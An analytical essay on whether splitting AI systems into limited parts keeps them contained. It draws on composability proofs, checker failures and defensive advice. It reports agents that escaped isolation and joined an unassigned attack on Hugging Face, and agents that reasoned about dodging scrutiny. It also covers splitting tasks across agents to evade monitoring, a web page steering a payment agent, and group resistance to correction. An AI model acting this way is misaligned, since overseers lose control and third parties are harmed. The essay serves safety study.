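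This argument largely doesn't apply to Drexler's proposal, because a service can act without a person's approval, as the payer does when it sends money. Drexler agrees that machines will take over decisions where speed counts. An office could let its system complete any order under $5,000 and have the manager review the rules once a week. It would lose almost no time, and the payer would still be unable to read email or pay a ninth supplier. This reply works less well for role architectures, which rely on a person to choose among plans. If competition removes that person, only the limits on the parts remain as protection, and competitors have a reason to loosen those too whenever a limit loses them a sale.

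A tool might even recommend that it be made an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of everything the client has, including the AI itself. A planner asked to find the cheapest way to furnish fifty offices could sensibly propose negotiating with the suppliers itself. An accurate view of its own abilities would be enough to lead it to suggest this, even if it had no wish for power. The manager can refuse, and Drexler would have the planner offer several options without optimising them to win her over. But if the proposal would save money, many managers would accept it.

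### What separation costs

Gwern also argues that a system learns and thinks better when it can choose what to do. A planner that can look things up might notice that two offers differ by $2 and ask those two suppliers about their guarantees. A separate searcher that has to deliver everything in advance must collect the guarantee, delivery date, stock, price and return policy from all eight suppliers, a total of 40 facts, most of them useless. Gwern extends the point to choosing which data to train on, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a question. He adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool's performance, because it can choose not to act. He notes that this assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when not to act. The proof also compares only performance and leaves out any harm the agent might do while learning.

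Many of these choices can stay inside the system. A model can pick its own training examples or think longer about a hard question without access to a bank account, and a planner can send the searcher a follow-up question without being able to make payments. Defenders can also point to language models, which gained much of their ability by predicting text, without choosing actions in the world. Gwern answers that the text comes from people pursuing goals, so a model that learns to predict it also learns to imitate agents. Drexler agrees that language models can play agents, including malicious ones, but he takes this as a reason to keep each role narrow and short.

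Dividing an AI system into parts always loses some information, as the Cartesian cut between a model and its runtime does. Kim, Gu and colleagues found with financial analysis and Minecraft that how much this matters depends on the task. Hyland and colleagues accept this and recommend a single agent for work that depends on one continuous line of reasoning.

Those experiments tested only half of the proposal, though. They divided each job among general-purpose models, so they provide little evidence about how much performance would fall if the models' abilities were limited. The closest evidence is that groups doing web research lost less performance from a weak orchestrator than from weak workers. If that holds more widely, developers could limit the orchestrator, the part that most worries Hyland and colleagues, with only a modest loss of performance, but would lose more by replacing the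 workers with weaker specialists.

### Is an organisation of services an agent after all?

Services that coordinate well enough may together behave like the single agent Drexler wanted to avoid, but he calls the case for treating every such system as one agent extraordinarily weak. Even if each service is perfectly rational, the group needn't maximise any single utility function. A client can ask competing services the same question, which is impossible with a single agent. And a service that is a fixed function, always giving the same output for the same input, can't negotiate a secret deal with the others.

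Services can together form an agent, but they don't have to. The purchasing system passed the causal test for agency when its checker responded to complaints about broken chairs, even though no part was in charge. Drexler finds "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects combinations of services to produce some unintended agent-like behaviour.

The scope of a system's aim seems to matter more than whether the system is called an agent. A purchasing system that switches suppliers when chairs break may count as an agent, but it is finished once the office has twenty good chairs. If the same parts are told to keep raising the company's profits, each can still have a narrow task and run only briefly, while the shared record preserves the aim from month to month. The system as a whole would then have uses for money and influence that none of its parts has. Drexler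 singles out systems that maximise money as a particularly difficult problem. The whole system therefore needs a limited assignment as well as limited parts, and whether that would keep it contained is a separate question.

Someone could also deliberately use safe services to build a dangerous agent, and Drexler accepts that the services he proposes would make this easier. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* makes a similar point about tools but doesn't treat it as a reason to stop working on them. Almost any method for building AI that follows instructions would also help people build AI that does harm.

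### Who predicted 2025 and 2026 better?

Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. He made it before GPT-3 (2020), when few people used AI systems that acted for them. By 2026, companies were competing to sell agents, and *Aren’t AIs just tools?* gives the same reason he did, that customers want them. People now run personal agents such as OpenClaw. Hyland and colleagues describe how OpenClaw led to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write to one another with little human oversight.

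His prediction about intelligence has a more mixed record. Training models on the results of their own actions has become more important, as he would expect, but that training builds on abilities the models gained by predicting text.

Drexler was wrong about how narrow the components would be. In 2019 he expected diminishing returns from broadening one system to cover the whole range of human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what such a system would be. Developers have since built models that cover much of that range. He was more accurate about how people would put systems together. Most agents combine a model with separate tools, stored records and permissions. Shared protocols such as MCP and A2A let agents from different developers connect to tools and to each other. It is still unclear whether people will keep strategic decisions for themselves, as he predicted, because delegating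 errands and programming tasks to agents doesn't test this.

The popularity of agents is evidence of what people want, but a system of limited parts might also have satisfied them. Few developers have seriously tried to build one. Hyland and colleagues observe that networks of agents are forming around systems that nobody designed to be limited. An office can now easily connect agents from three companies, one to search, one to plan and one to make payments, and each may contain a general model that could do all three jobs.

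## Does dividing an AI system guarantee that it stays contained?

A system is contained if its effects stay within the limits its operators set. People who build AI out of limited parts may expect the system to be contained by design, reasoning that if every part is limited, the whole must be too.

The purchasing system shows that this inference is invalid. Suppose the searcher can read any website but can't send money, while the payer can send money to any supplier in the shared record but can't open a website. A fraudster puts up a page that offers office chairs for $20 each and gives an account number. The searcher copies the offer into the record. The checker compares the price of twenty chairs, $400, with the $5,000 limit and marks the offer as allowed. The payer then sends the office's money to the fraudster, whose offer is the cheapest one allowed. Neither the searcher nor the payer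 could have done this alone, and both stayed within their limits.

Engineers join parts so that the whole can do things that no part can do alone. None of the four parts can buy a chair by itself. So we can't infer the system's limits from a list of each part's limits.

Some properties compose, meaning that the whole has them whenever every part has them. If no part of a chair contains lead, neither does the chair. Other limits add up, so four payers that can each spend $5,000 a month can together spend no more than $20,000. But connected parts can do things that none of them can do alone, so someone has to show, for each kind of limit, that it still holds once the parts are connected.

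### Secure components that leak together

Computer scientists faced this problem in the 1980s, when they wanted to check the components of a secure system separately and then connect them. One property they checked for was noninterference, which means that people without clearance can't learn anything from a component's public behaviour about the confidential messages it receives. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, McCullough (1988) showed that components with this kind of property can form a system that lacks it.

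In an example like his, two machines, A and B, send confidential messages. Each sends a random number, as likely to be odd as even. At the end of the day, each publicly announces whether the total number of confidential messages it sent and received was odd or even. Suppose headquarters also sends confidential orders to A. Nobody can learn anything about the orders from A's announcement, because A's own random messages could have made the total odd or even however many orders it received.

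If the machines are connected so that each sends all its messages to the other, every message between them counts in both totals, so the totals differ only by the number of orders from headquarters. If the machines exchange seven messages and headquarters sends three orders, A announces "even" (ten) and B announces "odd" (seven). If headquarters sends two orders instead, both announce "odd". Anyone who hears both announcements can therefore work out whether the number of orders was odd or even.

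The leak depends on messages going both ways. If B sent its messages somewhere else, they would count only in B's total and hide the pattern. McCullough suspected that connecting components without such feedback always preserves noninterference, and Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved it. They also found a way to preserve it when components are connected with feedback. McCullough proposed replacing noninterference with restrictiveness, a different property that survives when components are connected (*Formal approaches to information hiding*, 2011).

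Engineers can build a secure system from separately checked components, but they have to choose a security property that carries over from the components to the whole system, or control how the components are connected. AI agents that send each other messages and wait for replies create feedback, which can make the whole system insecure even when each agent is secure on its own.

### A spacecraft that was lost while its parts worked

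Safety engineers have drawn a similar conclusion from accidents. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its components. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that disappeared during its descent in December 1999.

The lander had sensors in its legs to detect the ground, so that the software could shut down the engines on landing. But the sensors could also produce a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, high above the surface. The software probably stored this signal and shut down the engines as soon as it began using the sensor data, about 40 metres up. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour. Investigators considered this the most probable cause of the loss, but nobody can confirm it because the lander sent no data during its descent.

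If they were right, nothing broke. The legs unfolded properly, the sensors responded to movement, and the software met its written requirements, which didn't mention the false signal. The requirements could be counted as a faulty part, but only someone who considered the legs and the software together could have found the fault.

Leveson therefore recommends starting from what must never happen to the whole system and working out what each part has to do to prevent it. For the lander, the engines must never stop before it reaches the ground, so the software has to discard any signal caused by the legs unfolding. For the office, money must never go to a supplier the manager hasn't approved. The payer's rule about the cheapest allowed offer doesn't ensure this, even if the payer follows it perfectly.

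### Recent proofs about AI agents

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes an AI system by its capabilities and the rules for which capabilities together produce another. His central example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. If f is forbidden, an agent with only u₁ or only u₂ is safe, but the two agents together are not. In the office, u₁ could be reading any website, u₂ paying any supplier in the record, and f sending money to whoever wrote a web page.

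Spera also proposes a test for groups. An engineer lists every minimal unsafe set, which is a set of capabilities that leads to something forbidden but wouldn't if any one of them were missing. The group is unsafe if and only if the combined capabilities of its agents include one of the listed sets. The purchasing system fails because its agents together have both u₁ and u₂. If the payer can pay only eight approved suppliers, u₂ is missing and this particular danger disappears. Compiling the list can take an impractically long time for a large system, but it only has to be done once for a given set of rules.

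The test can only catch risks that its rules cover. If nobody wrote down that a website can influence a payment, a system can pass the test and still let the fraudulent order through. The test can also be too strict, because it treats the agents as if they shared everything, even when a reliable barrier separates them. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied for decades how harmless permissions combine into harmful ones. He works for a company and has a provisional patent on his methods. His data suggest that combinations matter in practice. In 900 records of AI systems using several tools, 42.6% included a step that required two or more capabilities at once, though this doesn't show how many of those steps were dangerous.

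*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that exchange messages. In its example, one kind of agent only sends a number. Another kind does something dangerous if it receives its secret number, and otherwise stops. Each agent is safe by itself, and a pair is dangerous only if the number sent matches the secret number.

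Therefore, no list of approved agents can separate the safe pairs from the dangerous ones. Suppose sender 1 and receiver 1 use one number, and sender 2 and receiver 2 use another. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are safe together, so both have to be on the list. Sender 2 and receiver 1 are also safe together, so they have to be on it too. The list then includes both sender 1 and receiver 1, which are dangerous together.

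A stricter list could avoid this by leaving out both receivers, since each would do something dangerous if it received a certain message. A tester would have to find out how each agent responds to every message it might receive, not only how it behaves alone. The office would lose some harmless pairs along with the dangerous ones.

Franco and Gershenson give another example that defeats even the stricter list. They divide a dangerous program into two halves that are each harmless alone. One agent runs the first half and sends the result to another, which runs the second. Neither agent ever runs the dangerous program, whatever messages it receives. A monitor could in principle recognise the program from both agents' records, but not from only one agent's, however good the monitor is.

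People have already exploited this weakness. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that used Anthropic's model Claude for a spying campaign. The group got past Anthropic's monitoring by dividing the campaign into tasks that looked harmless and having separate Claude agents carry them out.

The office could test the whole system instead of its parts, but the number of cases grows quickly. If each of four parts has 48 cases, as the payer did, there are 48⁴ combinations, or about 5.3 million, before considering the order of events. Franco and Gershenson prove that checking a large group can be extremely hard even if each agent is simple enough to check completely. This is a worst-case result, so a particular purchasing system may be much easier to check. They also point out that their results rule out verifying every possible agent, but not building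 safe ones.

### Checks that fail together

The office might respond by adding more checkers. Suppose four checkers each miss one bad order in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four miss a given bad order is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000.

But suppose 2% of bad orders have a fault that no checker can detect, perhaps because all the checkers rely on the same outdated list of suppliers. The chance that a bad order gets past n checkers is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1ⁿ.

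| Checkers | Bad orders missed, independent mistakes | Bad orders missed, with a 2% shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.98% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.01% |

With four checkers, about 200 times as many bad orders get through as the office would expect if it ignored the shared fault. A fifth checker would make almost no difference. The office would do better to give one of the four a different list.

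Copies of one language model share blind spots because they have the same internal settings. If the model never learned to recognise a certain kind of fraud, no copy can recognise it. Random token choice makes the copies' answers vary, but doesn't give any of them knowledge the others lack.

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often two agents fail together when one hands its work to the other. They ran 18,000 tasks and scored the results with fixed rules rather than another model. When both agents used the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. For example, if at least one agent fails on 1,000 of 10,000 tasks, both fail on 900. Each agent then fails on about 950, and if their failures were independent, we would expect both to fail on only about 90.

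Some of these shared failures might have happened because the first agent passed bad work to the second. But the agents failed together significantly less often when they used different models, so sharing a model must account for at least part of the effect. Whether the different models came from the same company made no further difference.

Different models don't fail independently either. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models estimated quantities that nobody could be expected to know exactly. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91, depending on the data, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from different models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Human forecasters' errors typically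 have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

Voting can't fix mistakes that most of the voters make. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave fifteen models multiple-choice questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Using more accurate models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors are more alike.

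These last four studies are about facts and forecasts, not about catching dangerous actions, so their numbers don't carry over directly to safety checks. They are still good evidence against multiplying the failure rates of several AI checkers, which assumes the checkers fail independently.

### General ability spread across many agents

A group of agents could also develop abilities that its operators never tested for. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. They call this patchwork AGI and think safety research has neglected it because most methods are designed for a single powerful system.

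Tomašev and colleagues argue that if enough agents with different skills can find and hire each other, the network might eventually be able to do anything that people routinely do. Their example is a financial report that an orchestrator and three specialists can produce together but none could produce alone.

The network might reach that point gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. It might not need an orchestrator at all if agents can discover each other's skills. People could also be part of the network, doing small jobs without setting its goals. Because nobody would have built the network as one product, the change might go unnoticed. Developers can test a new model before releasing it, but there may be no equivalent moment to test a network that grows one agent at a time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems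 none of their members can solve, and for clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

*Distributional AGI Safety* reports no experiments, and some evidence counts against its prediction. In the experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues, groups often did no better than one agent. Anderson cites an experiment by Anthropic in which swarms of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as single agents that processed the same amount of text. Single agents have also improved. The paper describes most models as unable to complete software tasks that take a person three hours. By May 2026, the testing organisation METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time.

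A single model may therefore become generally capable before a network does. But containment can fail long before then. The purchasing system sent $400 to a fraudster, though it is nowhere near generally intelligent.

Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of defence, including rules for how agents may deal with each other, safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and legal liability. No layer has to be perfect, but they say the layers together will be robust enough only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. If copies of one model check the agents, monitor the network and judge whether the agents kept to their contracts, a single blind spot in that model could affect most of the layers.

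### The attack that nobody assigned

According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated communicated with each other and organised under coordinators in July 2026. Some 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face that nobody had assigned. These figures may change, because the outside investigators examined only a small part of the episode and relied on AI agents that sometimes made mistakes.

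Many commentators described the agents as a civilisation or a conspiracy. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects to treating them as "a unified sentient entity with malicious intent". He points out that each agent is only a language model and a runtime working in a loop. He argues that the alarming remarks in the agents' written reasoning prove little, because such reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer and because models have learned from many stories about AI running amok.

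Newport first described the swarm as a way of managing prompts, in which one program hands parts of its task to others. After readers pointed out that OpenAI had started the agents separately, he added a correction on 1 September, saying that there were many hundreds of independent programs that gave each other little or no direction. He added that the model had reportedly been tuned for cooperation, so perhaps it wasn't surprising that the programs communicated.

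Other readers defended describing the agents as if they had goals. One argued that this makes complicated events easier to summarise and gives testable predictions. For example, the agents seemed concerned that OpenAI's scoring system would examine how they had found their answers. If that concern explains what they did, agents that expected no such examination should behave differently. Someone could run this experiment, which is close to the causal test for agency, but the published accounts don't report one.

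The dispute is partly about sentience, which List thinks a group agent doesn't need. So even if Newport is right that the agents weren't sentient, they could still have formed a group agent. Anderson leaves open whether they did. Contact with the group may have made each agent behave worse than it otherwise would have, or the group may itself have been an agent, and a worse one than its members. Some agents justified continuing by noting that their peers were doing the same, which fits either explanation. Anderson also cautions that agents probably joined only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have influenced them less than it seems.

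Containment failed on all of these readings. OpenAI had limited the agents to working separately and within the test, and their effects went beyond both limits. Newport doesn't dispute this. He calls the system unreliable and dangerous, and wants companies to be liable for the damage such systems cause.

The case is weaker evidence about what careful operators could achieve because, according to Anderson, OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse. The attack shows that starting agents separately doesn't keep them separate, but not that they would have got past a monitored barrier.

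### When dividing a system does reduce risk

Dividing a system gives its operators places to set limits. Tomašev and colleagues think a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single agent, because operators can regulate messages between agents more easily than reasoning inside a model. The benefits claimed for limited parts, such as easier testing and repair, don't depend on the invalid inference either. Whether a particular division also keeps the system contained depends on conditions that the operators can check.

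Division is most reliable when the whole system lacks something the harm requires. If the payer can pay only eight approved suppliers and no part can change the list, the fraudster gets nothing, however the parts work together. An engineer can check this on paper by pooling the parts' capabilities, as Spera proposes. She can also give one skilled tester the permissions of every part and ask him to send money to a stranger. If he can't do it, the parts probably can't either, though they may find a way he missed.

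Often the system needs the dangerous combination to do its job. An office that buys from new suppliers, for example, has to read websites and pay people it has never dealt with. Containment then depends on what can pass between the parts. *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* notes that a completely separable system is secure under any reasonable definition, but real systems are unlikely to be separable. Tomašev and colleagues call the same difficulty a leakage problem because every channel that makes a group of agents useful can also let harm out.

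A narrow, fixed channel is a compromise. The searcher could be allowed to enter only a supplier's name, a price and a delivery date, while a person finds and enters the account number. To look for other routes, an engineer could put a harmless made-up word into the searcher's private notes and see whether it turns up anywhere else, which would reveal a route she didn't know about. This test can miss routes, so she should also list everything the parts share, such as storage, accounts and websites. Even a small remaining route can matter, as it seems to have done for the split-brain patient who kept a centimetre of connecting fibres.

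Limits also have to apply to the system's total effects, because a system can get round a limit on single orders by splitting a purchase into several. A monthly limit in the bank's software, which no part can change, would cap the loss even if every part malfunctioned. An engineer can test this limit without predicting what a model will do, by replacing the models with a simple program that tries to spend as much as possible in every permitted way. But a limit on totals works only for harm that builds up and can be counted. It wouldn't help if the searcher published the office's bank password, because publishing it once would do the damage.

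If the office relies on several checkers, they should fail for different reasons. To test two checkers, the office can plant 1,000 bad orders and count how many both miss. Suppose each misses 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss about 10 of the same orders. If both miss the same 90, the second checker catches only 10 of the 100 that the first missed, and the office should replace it with something different, such as a fixed rule or a person. Bhardwaj and colleagues also recommend measuring joint failures instead of multiplying separate failure rates. Their method gives a minimum success rate that a system should achieve, without assuming independence. For one system with four stages, measuring more about which stages succeeded together raised this guaranteed minimum from about 25% to 41%.

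Finally, someone has to be able to see and stop the whole system. A monitor that reads every part's records can detect a forbidden task that the parts have divided among themselves. Anderson recommends using a model from a different family than the agents', so that the monitor is less likely to have the same faults. The monitor should have no power except to halt the system, for the same reason that Hyland and colleagues would limit the orchestrator. Operators can test the monitor by dividing a forbidden but harmless practice task into innocent-looking pieces and checking whether it detects the task.

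Operators need to test separately whether they can stop the system. Anderson cites research showing that agents can resist correction as a group even when each accepts it individually. Tomašev and colleagues add that operators have to keep track of tasks the agents have passed on to others. The office manager could freeze the shared record in the middle of an order and count the payments that still go out over the next hour, including any made by outside agents her system has hired.
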